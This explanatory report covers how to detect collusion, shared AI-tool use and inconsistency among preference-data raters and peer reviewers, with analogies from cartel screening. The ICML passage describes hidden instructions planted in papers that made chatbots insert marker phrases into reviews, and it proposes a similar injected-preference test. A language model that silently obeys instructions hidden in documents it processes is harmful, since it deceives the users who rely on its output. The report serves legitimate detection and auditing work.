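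The penalty on helpfulness makes it harder for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the main algorithm's requirements except the one for helpfulness. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many will never get enough, because raters soon move on to newer posts.

X also requires a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings and waits briefly before displaying each successful note. It has tightened its rating thresholds over time, but in late 2025 it added a second algorithm that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Truong and colleagues used the code from June 2025, so their results do not cover that algorithm. Fewer ratings per note could make a small ring more powerful, but neither study measured this.

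### What carries over to closed preference datasets

An AI developer that hires raters has much more data on each person than Arena has on a typical visitor. The workers behind HH-RLHF averaged more than 1,000 comparisons each. If 200 of a worker's comparisons involved a model that other raters picked half the time, and the worker picked it 130 times, that count would be about four standard deviations above the expected 100. Tests of single raters, which are nearly useless for most Arena visitors, could therefore work well on contract raters. The developer also controls who joins and who judges what, although the trade in rater accounts weakens its control over who joins.

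These studies provide little evidence about paid raters who share answers to save effort or earn a bonus, because volunteers have no pay at stake and the simulated voters and raters were all designed to change a result.

Colluding groups in public systems can also see whether they are succeeding. Arena's voters learn the models' names right after each vote, and X's raters can see whether a note appears or disappears. Raters in a closed project may wait months for the finished model and still not know how their labels affected it. This makes it harder for an outsider to pay raters for results, but it also hides the damage from everyone except the developer. The developer could look for the same sign as on X by tracking how often each model or type of answer wins, separately for each vendor. If a type of answer started losing more often among one vendor's raters but not among the others', that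 vendor's labels would be worth investigating.

The Community Notes algorithm itself is harder to transfer because it needs many ratings of each item, and preference datasets usually have one to five. A developer could instead estimate a viewpoint for each model or type of answer, each of which appears in many comparisons. This would help explain agreement among honest raters with similar tastes, so that it no longer looked suspicious. But the algorithm cannot distinguish shared taste from collusion. If a large ring always voted the same way, the algorithm could treat its agenda as another viewpoint, and the audit would miss the ring's excess agreement.

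## Telling collusion from shared training, shared views and shared AI tools

Raters can agree far more often than auditors expect without colluding. They may have learned from the same trainer, hold the same political views or paste their questions into the same chatbot. The best clues to the cause are which items they agree on, who else agrees with them and when the agreement began.

### Guidelines, trainers and forums

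A company's training can make its raters agree on unpopular choices. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors check, among other things, that ChatGPT's responses are not too sycophantic (flattering or overly agreeable). Two well-trained contractors would both reject a flattering response that most people like. A test that predicts labels from popularity would count this as a shared unpopular choice, which is normally strong evidence of copying.

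Agreement that comes from guidelines should disappear on items the guidelines do not cover. An auditor can therefore mix in pairs of responses that the guidelines give no reason to choose between, such as two equally good recipes. If honest raters split evenly on these, two of them should match on 20 of 40 pairs, give or take 3. Raters who share answers might match on 35. This works only if the platform shuffles the order of the responses separately for each rater.

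A company can test whether a new rule causes raters to agree by giving it to a random half of its teams a week early. If the rule is the cause, agreement should rise in those teams first. The company can also assign new raters to trainers at random. If trainers cause the agreement, people with the same trainer should agree equally often whether or not they work in the same team.

Worker forums can have a similar effect on single items. One contractor told Cox about Slack channels where people seek advice, often by posting an example and asking "Is this AI?" The answer is usually yes, and everyone who reads it may then judge the example the same way. A company that keeps the messages can compare labels from before and after a post. If 24 of 40 raters picked response A before it and 38 of 40 picked A afterwards, the discussion probably changed their minds. Open discussion like this isn't collusion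 unless members privately agree to submit the group's answer whatever they think themselves.

### Culture, politics and the meaning of "helpful"

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research which found that people's beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. Raters can also understand the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so showing them the same item twice would not reveal the difference.

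Shared views produce agreement even between raters who have never met, while collusion produces it only among the ring's members. Suppose 20 suspects at one vendor match one another on 74% of contested items. If they match raters with similar views at another vendor on 73%, shared views explain nearly all of the agreement. If they match those raters on only 66%, something else within the first vendor is probably adding to the agreement, and it could be a trainer, a forum or a ring. A short survey at hiring, before anyone is under suspicion, would help the auditor find raters with similar views.

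### When honest inconsistency is not random

Tests for excess agreement usually treat whatever the model cannot predict about an honest rater as random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this assumption is wrong for at least two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, they examined three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

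In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so their inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

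The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also don't settle whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Either way, honest raters can lean the same way without contact.

Raters who lean the same way on particular topics could be mistaken for colluders. Suppose half the raters call 70% of borderline prompts about drugs harmful but only 30% of those about weapons, and the other half do the reverse. If both topics are equally common, every rater calls half the prompts harmful overall. A model with a single leniency setting for each rater would predict that any two raters match 50% of the time, but two from the same half match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). That excess is 1.6 standard deviations over 100 shared prompts and 3.9 over 600, so collecting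 more data makes the false accusation of collusion look more convincing.

An auditor can reduce this risk by estimating each rater's leniency separately for each topic, although this may also hide a ring that targets one topic. It also helps to run the same test on pairs who almost certainly had no contact, such as raters hired by different vendors in different years. If many of those pairs also show large residual correlations, the model of honest behaviour is wrong.

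### Tired raters and lone saboteurs

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. For example, workers who move from labelling disturbing content to comparing chatbot answers might still be strained by the earlier work. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. If it is right, the effect should vary with working hours and workload. An auditor could show raters comparable items in the first and fifth hours of a shift. If they pick the shorter response 50% of the time in the first hour and 65% in the fifth, tiredness is a likely cause. Members of a collusion ring would tend to agree on their target items at any hour.

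Some raters give bad answers on purpose without any accomplices. One contractor told Cox about choosing at random or picking the worst response to sabotage the training of AI models. Ten people who separately picked the worst response would share many unpopular choices and look like a ring. The pairs of equally good responses described above can distinguish independent saboteurs from a ring, because those pairs have no worst response and the saboteurs should match only about half the time.

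### One chatbot behind many raters

Two raters who paste the same comparison into the same chatbot will often get the same verdict, including the same mistakes. Suppose each does this for a random half of their items, and the chatbot always gives both raters the same answer to the same comparison. Both will have used it on a quarter of the items they share. If they match on 65% of the other shared items, they will match on about 74% overall (25% + 75% × 65%).

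Written answers from people who use AI tools can also look copied. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people on two recruitment platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They suspected AI use when people repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere, copied the survey's text and pasted in an outside answer, or admitted using AI. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. Six of those 16 chose Alan Turing, so an investigator might well suspect copying.

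Researchers already use similarity between workers' answers as a sign of AI use, but it could also point to a collusion ring. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones. Fourteen of the 44 had noticed high similarity between workers.

Estimates of how many paid participants use AI vary widely. In the same five-minute survey, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They also found closely related internet addresses among 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk and none on Prolific. Some of these participants may have worked together, or one person may have run several accounts, so AI use and coordination can occur in the same pool.

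The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to their Prolific records. Although 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The share of AI-assisted submissions across Prolific could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services, or lower, because they were all regular ChatGPT users.

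Just 21 heavy users accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, a concentration the average doesn't show. If a pool of 1,000 raters followed this pattern, about 50 people would produce most of the AI-assisted answers, and a search for dense groups might flag them as a ring.

Existing safeguards would not catch many AI-assisted submissions. About half of these submissions included AI help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, but Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended answers. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision.

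These are mostly academic studies, and nobody has published a comparable rate for commercial preference labelling. Contractors told Cox that people on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

To test for a shared chatbot, an auditor can put the same items to several popular assistants and add their answers to the model of honest behaviour. If two suspects' excess agreement disappears once the model includes one assistant's answers, they probably both used that assistant. The most informative items are those where the assistant disagrees with most people. High overall agreement with an AI model is weak evidence that a rater used one, because *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026)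 found that AI models agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

Tracking on-page behaviour such as pasting is less useful for detecting AI use in preference labelling than in surveys, because a rater who asks a chatbot which response is better only has to click on the answer. Speed is also unreliable. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers took unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI typically took longer than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

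### ICML's hidden phrases

In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML used a more direct method and made chatbots mark their own output. Its Policy A banned reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Authors who insisted on Policy A for their own papers had to be willing to follow it as reviewers, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

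*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to each paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the result would probably submit both phrases without realising it.

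The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. Someone checked each review by hand to rule out reviewers who were only pointing out the hidden text. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whom authors must nominate in return for having their papers reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used language models for more than half of their reviews.

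The true number of violations was probably higher, because reviewers could easily get around the method and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that a 2025 AI conference found 21% of its reviews were likely AI-generated. That figure is not directly comparable, because ICML counted only violations of Policy A.

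### Why the chance of a false match is known

Most tests for excess agreement depend on a model of how honest people behave, and that model may be wrong. ICML's method doesn't need one, because the organisers chose the phrases at random and a reviewer who never saw them could not have been influenced by the choice. If a human-written review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, it contains 45 of the roughly 14.5 billion possible pairs. The chance that the organisers drew one of those 45 is about 1 in 320 million, whatever the reviewer's writing style.

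Even if all of the conference's roughly 80,000 reviews contained ten dictionary phrases each, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 4,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the actual reviews under Policy A.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) and also made it work with much smaller dictionaries. One of their markers is an opening phrase drawn from 1,200 possibilities. A review could match its marker by chance with a probability of up to 1 in 1,200, so a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 reviews would never flag anyone. They instead count how many reviews begin with any of the 1,200 phrases before checking which phrase belongs to which review. If at most 60 do, the expected number of false matches is at most 60/1,200, or 0.05, so the chance of even one is at most 5%.

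A company could apply the same idea to preference labels. In each of 20 test comparisons, it could hide an instruction telling a chatbot to prefer response A or response B, chosen by coin toss. An honest rater would pick the response named in the instruction about half the time, whatever their tastes, and would have about a 1 in a million chance of matching all 20. The company would have to discard these labels afterwards, and the test would fail if raters' chatbots ignored the hidden text.

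### What a marked review proves

A marked review is strong evidence that a language model processed the paper and that some of the model's output reached the review. It does not show whether the reviewer or the model formed the opinion. It also does not show that the reviewer had contact with anyone. Because ICML drew its phrases once for each paper, two reviewers who separately uploaded the same paper could submit reviews containing the same two phrases.

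Giving every reviewer a differently marked copy would provide more information. If Alice's review contained the marker phrases from Bob's copy, Bob's file, or text a chatbot produced from it, had almost certainly reached her. That would be evidence of contact, but investigators would still have to find out whether the two had agreed on a verdict.

### Objections to hidden prompts

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some reviewers complained. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made the instructions visible. Auer assumed that the first paper's authors had planted them to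 cheat and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second one. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers, but others may have penalised them without asking.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. She found the same prompt in all four papers she had to review and in her own. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, the calculation above would not apply, because the phrases were not drawn at random. One of the phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. The organisers declined to discuss the details, so outsiders cannot tell how they guarded against such coincidences.

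Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and helped develop the method, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and had identified hundreds of reviewers who broke the rules. Shah also reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot without any effort. Shah's reply is a good answer to doubts about whether the method works, but Auer's objection about trust is harder to settle. That objection carries less weight at ICML, where reviewers had agreed not to use language models and the method soon became public.

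### Should a shared tool count as collusion?

ICML treats collusion and breaking its AI policy as separate offences. Its rules for reviewers forbid collusion "whether explicit or tacit" and give the example of an arrangement between authors and reviewers to obtain favourable reviews. Its *Peer-review Ethics* lists breaking the AI policy as a neglect of reviewing duties.

There is a case for treating shared use of an AI tool like collusion. Five raters who submit the same chatbot's verdict provide only one independent judgment, as do five members of a collusion ring, and both groups hide its source. The raters' shared errors can also favour one side. Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted, and these reviews often recommended higher scores. Someone who knows that many colleagues secretly use the same chatbot might even be considered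 part of a tacit arrangement.

People who separately use a chatbot are not colluding, because each could have acted without knowing what the others were doing. Reduced independence is not enough to make something collusion, since a company's own guidelines and trainers reduce independence too. A ring can also choose a target together and change it later, which people using chatbots separately cannot do. The remedies differ as well, since better pay or closer monitoring might stop people from using chatbots, but breaking up a ring requires finding out who is in contact with whom.

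When deciding how much weight to give the labels, an auditor can count everyone who relied on the same chatbot for an item as one rater, whether or not they colluded. An accusation of collusion should require evidence of an arrangement. Raters who share a prompt instructing a chatbot to favour one company's answers have such an arrangement, so they are colluding even if the chatbot picks every label.

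## Setting thresholds and acting on a flag

Before acting on a screen's flags, an auditor needs to know how many collusion rings it finds and how many honest people it flags. There are no published examples of collusion rings among labelers to test it on, so auditors have to create their own test cases. The results help them decide how to respond to a flag, from keeping a copy of the records to dismissing the rater.

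### Planting rings in the pool's own data

To plant a ring, the auditor copies the real dataset, picks some raters and changes their labels so that they agree more often. For example, to simulate 20 raters coordinating on a quarter of the items, the auditor gives them the same answer on each of those items that two or more of them judged, and leaves their other labels alone. The auditor then runs the screen, notes whether it flags the group, and repeats the process with a fresh copy and different raters. The screen's power for rings of that size and strength is the share of planted rings it flags.

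Jecmen and colleagues used 50 trials for each kind of ring. With that many trials, a measured power of 50% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Using 400 trials would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

The table shows what such a test might find in the earlier pool of 1,000 raters and 100,000 comparisons, with three random raters per comparison and 65% agreement between honest raters. The screen checks whole teams, and an honest team would reach its threshold less than once in 1,000 tries. With 50 teams of 20, the chance of flagging at least one honest team is about 5%.

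| Size of colluding team | Coordinates on 10% of items | On 25% | On 50% | On all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4% | 100% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 87% | 100% |
| 50 | 13% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting each column against team size gives a power curve, which shows the team size at which the screen stops working. This screen would almost always catch 50 people who coordinated on a quarter of their items, but would nearly always miss ten who coordinated on half of theirs. These figures come from a formula that assumes all honest raters behave alike. Planting simulated rings in real data avoids that assumption, because everyone outside the ring keeps their real habits.

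The auditor should also run the screen on the same people before changing their labels. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated conference, a test for pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers ranked the colluders at about the 29th percentile, where 0 is the most suspicious. The same people ranked at the 29th percentile when they were honest, so the ranking did not reflect their collusion.

### Confirmed cases and mock exercises

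Confirmed cases involve real colluders, but only those someone caught, so testing a screen on them can overstate its power. Suppose a platform has 20 blatant rings and 20 subtle ones, and its old screen exposed ten of the blatant ones. A new screen that catches 90% of blatant rings and no subtle ones would find nine of the ten confirmed rings but only 18 of all 40. Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate. A screen that finds nine of them could have a true power anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

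In a mock exercise, volunteers play the colluders, so the auditor knows who colluded and doesn't have to invent their tactics. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which students on a graduate AI course acted as reviewers for an imaginary conference with 28 papers. The students first bid according to their own interests. Most then worked in groups of two to four to get assigned to one another's papers, knowing that the organisers were looking for suspicious bids. The dataset contains 35 honest sets of bids and 31 malicious ones.

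Students who used either of the two most common tactics always got at least one of the papers they wanted. The researchers tried three simple screens that ranked reviewers from most to least suspicious. The best screen looked for reviewers with many negative bids and few positive ones, and it placed the colluders at around the 25th percentile. The other two placed them at around the 50th, no better than guessing. One of these looked for pairs who bid on each other's papers, which honest reviewers often do by chance at such a small conference. Some colluders had also stayed neutral on a partner's paper to avoid looking too closely connected.

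When the researchers scaled the data up to 5,000 reviewers and papers, the pair screen found most kinds of colluders very well. But it missed groups of three or four that bid in a circle, with A bidding on B's paper, B on C's and C on A's. Four of the students had used this tactic. An auditor who had planted only rings whose members all bid on one another's papers would have overestimated how well the screen detects collusion.

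Students with nothing at stake may behave differently from people whose careers or pay depend on the outcome, and the researchers advise using the data alongside other tests. An AI developer could run a similar exercise by paying some raters to make a chosen response win without getting caught. It could then plant their tactics in real data, at many sizes and strengths.

### Why most flags can be wrong

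When colluders are rare, most of a screen's flags can be wrong, as with the Swiss bid-rigging model. In a pool of 10,000 raters that includes 200 colluders, a screen that catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of honest raters will flag 180 colluders and 490 honest raters, so only 27% of its flags will be right.

The same result follows from the odds. Before the screen runs, the odds that a given rater is colluding are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A colluder is 18 times as likely as an honest rater to be flagged (90% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 49.

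The auditor won't know the true number of colluders. If there were only 50, about 8% of the flags would be correct. Estimating the number of colluders from the number of flags is unreliable, because 670 flags fit 200 colluders if the false-positive rate is 5%, but only about 83 if it is 6%. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of the flagged raters would give a better estimate.

A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Independence here means that honest raters flagged by one screen are no more likely than other honest raters to be flagged by the other, and that the same is true among colluders. The table assumes that both screens have the error rates above and that the auditor acts only when both flag the same person.

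| Signals | Colluders flagged | Honest raters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Two independent screens | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| Two screens that mistake the same specialists for colluders | 162 | 321 | 34% |

In the last row, 500 of the honest raters are specialists with similar tastes. Each screen flags 80% of these specialists and about 1% of other honest raters, so its overall false-positive rate is still 5%. But both screens tend to flag the same honest people, so the second flag multiplies the odds of collusion by about 1.4 instead of 18. Two tests of agreement on the same labels could easily have this problem. A test of agreement and a check for shared bank accounts are more likely to be independent, although friends or relatives might share both tastes and an account.

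### Combining bids, assignments and scores

The September 2026 simulation by Zhou and colleagues shows how collusion could affect bids, assignments and scores. In the version with about 18 colluders, the colluders gave the strongest possible bid to every paper they had agreed to support, compared with 16% to 18% of those papers when the same reviewers were honest. Collusion raised the share of intended assignments that went through from 23% to 64%. On a scale from 1 to 10, colluders scored their partners' papers 2.2 points higher than the honest reviewers of the same papers did.

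Zhou and colleagues advise investigators to compare reviewers' bids with those expected from their expertise. Investigators could then check whether suspicious pairs are assigned each other's papers unusually often and score them unusually high. The researchers did not test this combination, and the three checks are not independent. Conference software calculates assignments largely from bids, so an investigator who has seen the bids learns little more about a reviewer's intentions from the assignments.

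The scores add more evidence, because reviewers choose them later. Suppose honest reviewers' scores typically differ from their co-reviewers' average by 2 points. A single gap of 2.2 points would be ordinary, but an average gap of 2.2 points over nine reviews would be more than three standard errors above zero. The simulated rings had only two or three members, so investigators would probably have to follow a ring that size through several conferences to collect nine reviews. They should also check how other specialists score papers in the same field, since people may honestly prefer work like their own.

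In preference data, the equivalent signals are which items raters choose or skip, how often they rate the same items, and how they vote on those items. Zhou and colleagues say that signals like these should lead to an investigation but not count as direct evidence of misconduct.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The threshold for acting depends on the harm a mistake would do. If p is the probability that someone is colluding, B is the benefit of a step against a colluder and C is the harm it does to an honest person, the step is worthwhile when pB exceeds (1 - p)C. This is the same as

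p > C / (C + B).

If wrongly dismissing an honest rater is 19 times as bad as keeping a colluder, dismissal requires a probability of collusion above 95%. If giving an honest rater an extra batch of test items does a tenth as much harm as giving one to a colluder does good, extra testing requires a probability of only about 9%. A flag that is right 27% of the time therefore justifies more testing but not dismissal.

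| Step | Evidence that justifies it | Cost to an honest paid rater | Cost to an honest author or reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | One flag or a credible tip | Longer storage of personal data | Longer storage of personal data |
| Confirm on fresh data | One flag | None if the work is paid | Suspicion that may last until the next conference |
| Send control items | A flag that fresh data confirm | None if the work is paid | Extra unpaid reviewing |
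| Check accounts | A confirmed flag that similar raters do not share | Loss of privacy | Loss of privacy |
| Interview | The above, plus linked accounts or a suspicious result on control items | Stress and fear of losing work | Stress and possible rumours |
| Down-weight or exclude labels | A probable effect on the results, whatever its cause | None if pay and access to work continue | Loss of a fair review, which could sink a paper |
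| Retrain the model, or reopen decisions | A measurable change when the suspect labels are left out | None | An accepted paper may lose its place |
| Sanction | Evidence of an agreement, after the person has had a chance to respond | Lost income | Rejected papers, a damaged reputation and harm to co-authors |

The order of these steps can vary, but preserving records comes first because members of a ring may delete messages once they know that someone is looking. Excluding labels is easy to reverse if the developer keeps the originals, so it can come before an interview. Retraining is expensive, but the decision to retrain depends on whether the labels changed the model and does not require proof of anyone's guilt.

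Some measures can be taken without accusing anyone. AAAI (2026) received reports that people were arranging outside the conference system to bid on one another's papers. It was concerned about two-cycles, in which an author of paper A reviews paper B and an author of paper B reviews paper A. While its ethics process examined the reports, AAAI blocked two-cycles that resulted from mutual bids in its main assignment rounds. It also planned to audit the reviews in any remaining two-cycles for unusual or unsupported scores. Such a rule might prevent honest specialists from reviewing a suitable paper, but it wouldn't damage their reputations. For proven collusion, AAAI had announced penalties ranging from rejecting papers without review to bans of several years.

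### Confirming a flag on fresh data

Running the same test on new labels removes most flags caused by chance, but it does not clear honest specialists, who will agree just as often the second time. A better test is to make coordination difficult and check whether the suspicious pattern disappears.

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, tested their screen this way in Chicago's public schools. They looked for signs that teachers might have changed pupils' answers, such as identical blocks of answers and pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right. Three to four weeks after the original exam, the school district retested 117 classes with a different version, using specially trained staff who guarded the answer sheets. The screen or an anonymous tip had raised suspicion about 76 of the classes. The other 41 were controls, including some that had made large gains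 without suspicious answers and some chosen at random.

On the reading test, scores in the most suspicious classes fell by 16.2 points, slightly more than a typical pupil gains in a year. Scores rose slightly in classes with large gains but ordinary answers. In the random classes, some retested in reading and some in maths, scores fell by 2.3 points, so lower effort on the retest could explain only a small part of the drop. The district used the results to open investigations of 29 classes. The four classes identified by tips would not have met the screen's criteria, yet their reading scores fell by 6.8 points, so an auditor should not dismiss a tip just because the screen found nothing.

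An auditor of raters could use control items in a similar way. Suppose two suspects judge the same 200 comparisons, and a coin toss decides whether they receive each one in the same week or a month apart. If they agree on 85 of the 100 items received in the same week and 66 of the 100 received a month apart, the difference is about three standard errors. Shared taste could not easily explain this difference, because the items were split at random. Open discussion in a worker forum could also cause it, so the auditor should check the forum before accusing anyone. The test would miss colluding raters who save their answers or follow a standing rule, such as always voting for one company's model.

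If agreement falls when coordination becomes difficult, the auditor has good reason to check payment and device records and then interview the suspects separately. Interviews can also clear people. When Bajari and Ye discussed their results with road contractors, they learned of an innocent explanation that their model had left out.

### What competition authorities may do with a screen

Competition authorities treat a screen as a reason to open a case, but seldom as sufficient evidence to decide one. Screens can also help them drop cases. According to the OECD, Brazil's authority used three tests of fuel prices to reject groundless complaints about petrol station cartels.

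A screen may justify only part of an investigation. In January 2024, the European Commission searched the tyre maker Michelin because it suspected that tyre companies were using earnings calls to signal future prices to one another. The law firm Luther reports that the suspicion came partly from AI-assisted screening of public documents, which staff then reviewed by hand. In July 2025, the EU's General Court upheld the search for the more recent period but not for earlier years. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the Commission had no evidence dating from those years, only later references to them. As a result, the Commission cannot use seized evidence about the period before 16 January 2019, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025).

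A company that investigates its own raters does not face the same legal test, but it could adopt a similar limit. If a screen flags two people's labels from March, the auditor can reasonably examine their account records from around that time. Searching several years of their messages would require more evidence.

Statistics can occasionally support most of a final decision. The OECD describes a Mexican case in which medicine suppliers took turns winning at identical prices and had similar market shares. Prices fell when a new competitor entered. The competition authority also had evidence that the companies had been in contact, and Mexico's Supreme Court upheld its decision in 2015. An ordinary test of agreement between raters provides much weaker evidence. ICML could reject papers over its hidden phrases because it knew the chance of a false match.

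### Quiet removal or notice and appeal

The easiest response for a developer is to leave suspect labels out of training without telling anyone. This is quick, avoids accusing anyone, and keeps a ring from finding out which test caught it. Competition authorities often keep their screens secret for fear that cartels would learn to evade them. In the example with one screen, excluding everyone flagged would remove 90% of the colluders while losing only 6.7% of all raters.

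But quiet removal hides mistakes. If the screen tended to flag specialists, as in the earlier example, excluding the 670 raters it flagged would remove 400 of the 500 specialists, and the trained model might get worse on the questions they understood best. Nobody would complain, because the raters wouldn't know they had been excluded. Quiet removal can also harm raters if the platform uses the same flag to decide who gets more work. A rater could then lose most of their income without learning why or having a chance to explain.

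Ordinary accusations often fail, which strengthens the case for allowing appeals. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* covers 376 complaints about publications between 2017 and 2025. ACM dismissed 95 as outside its remit or lacking enough evidence to investigate. Of the 183 it investigated and resolved, including any appeals, it found no violation in 68, or 37%. Most recent complaints concern plagiarism and other authorship problems, so the figure for collusion could differ. In one case, a student had used ideas from a paper they were reviewing without telling their co-authors. ACM retracted the resulting paper and barred the student for two years, but did not otherwise penalise the co-authors.

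Appeals take time. ACM needed an average of 7.7 months to resolve the complaints it investigated. An author can usually keep working during that time, but a rater suspended without pay for that long would be severely penalized before the case was decided. A developer can avoid this by giving the rater ordinary paid work and keeping the new labels out of training until the case is over.

People who appeal need to know enough about the evidence to answer it. The OECD describes a merger case where the European Commission relied on a different economic model from the one it had shown the companies. The EU's Court of Justice held that this breached the companies' rights if seeing the model would have given them even a slight chance of a better defense. To protect sensitive material, authorities can restrict disclosure to a few people who must keep it confidential. Similarly, a developer could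 show the accused rater the disputed items and explain the allegation, while an independent reviewer examines the full method.

A developer can reasonably exclude a flagged rater's labels without telling them, as long as the rater's pay, access to work and record stay the same. If the flag affects any of these, the developer should tell the rater and let them appeal to someone who did not run the screen. Conferences should do the same before rejecting a flagged author's paper, since the decision also affects co-authors who may have known nothing about any collusion.

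## How colluders adapt, and what assignment rules can do

Colluders who know how an auditor tests for collusion can change their behaviour to pass the test. Economists have worked out when this makes a test useless or even harmful, and firms in a field experiment in Japan appear to have adapted in this way. Some rules for assigning items, combining labels and paying raters are harder to evade because they make collusion less rewarding without having to identify the colluders.

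### How a screen can help a cartel

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models firms that bid against one another in a long series of tenders and know that a competition authority will one day test their bids. A firm that fails the test faces an investigation and an expected penalty.

In one of their examples, a sensible-looking test makes collusion possible where it would otherwise fail. The test flags every firm in a market if the winning price suddenly jumps, because a jump can mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. Suppose two firms can do each job at no cost and the buyer will pay at most 100. If both bid 100, each wins half the time and earns 50 per tender on average. A firm that undercuts the other earns almost 100 once, but its rival then competes so hard that neither earns anything again. If the firms value the profit from each tender at only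 40% of the profit from the one before, colluding is worth about 83 to each (50 + 20 + 8 and so on). Undercutting pays better, so without the test the cartel fails.

With the screen in place, undercutting makes the price collapse, and both firms fail the test. If the penalty costs each firm more than about 17 in present value, it acts as the punishment for undercutting that the cartel lacked, so neither firm undercuts and the cartel survives.

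### Tests that an honest firm can always pass

Ortner and colleagues therefore recommend what they call safe tests. A test is safe if a firm that bids competitively will almost certainly pass once there is enough data, even if all its rivals are colluding. A cartel can't use such a test as a threat, because any member can leave, bid honestly and pass. Ortner and colleagues prove that safe tests do not meaningfully increase what firms can gain from colluding, and hardly affect firms that compete. In an appendix to a revised version of the paper, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025) add that the result holds for tests of a firm's whole record, provided recent bids count for more and more.

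Bajari and Ye's independence test is safe if their assumptions about costs hold, because a firm that doesn't communicate with its rivals can't match the unexplained part of its bids to theirs. Two other familiar tests are not safe. An honest firm bidding against a cartel may fail Bajari and Ye's exchangeability test, because it faces different competition than the cartel's members do and so bids differently. The usual variance screen flags a whole tender, including any honest firm that took part. An authority can fix this by acting only against firms that also fail a safe test.

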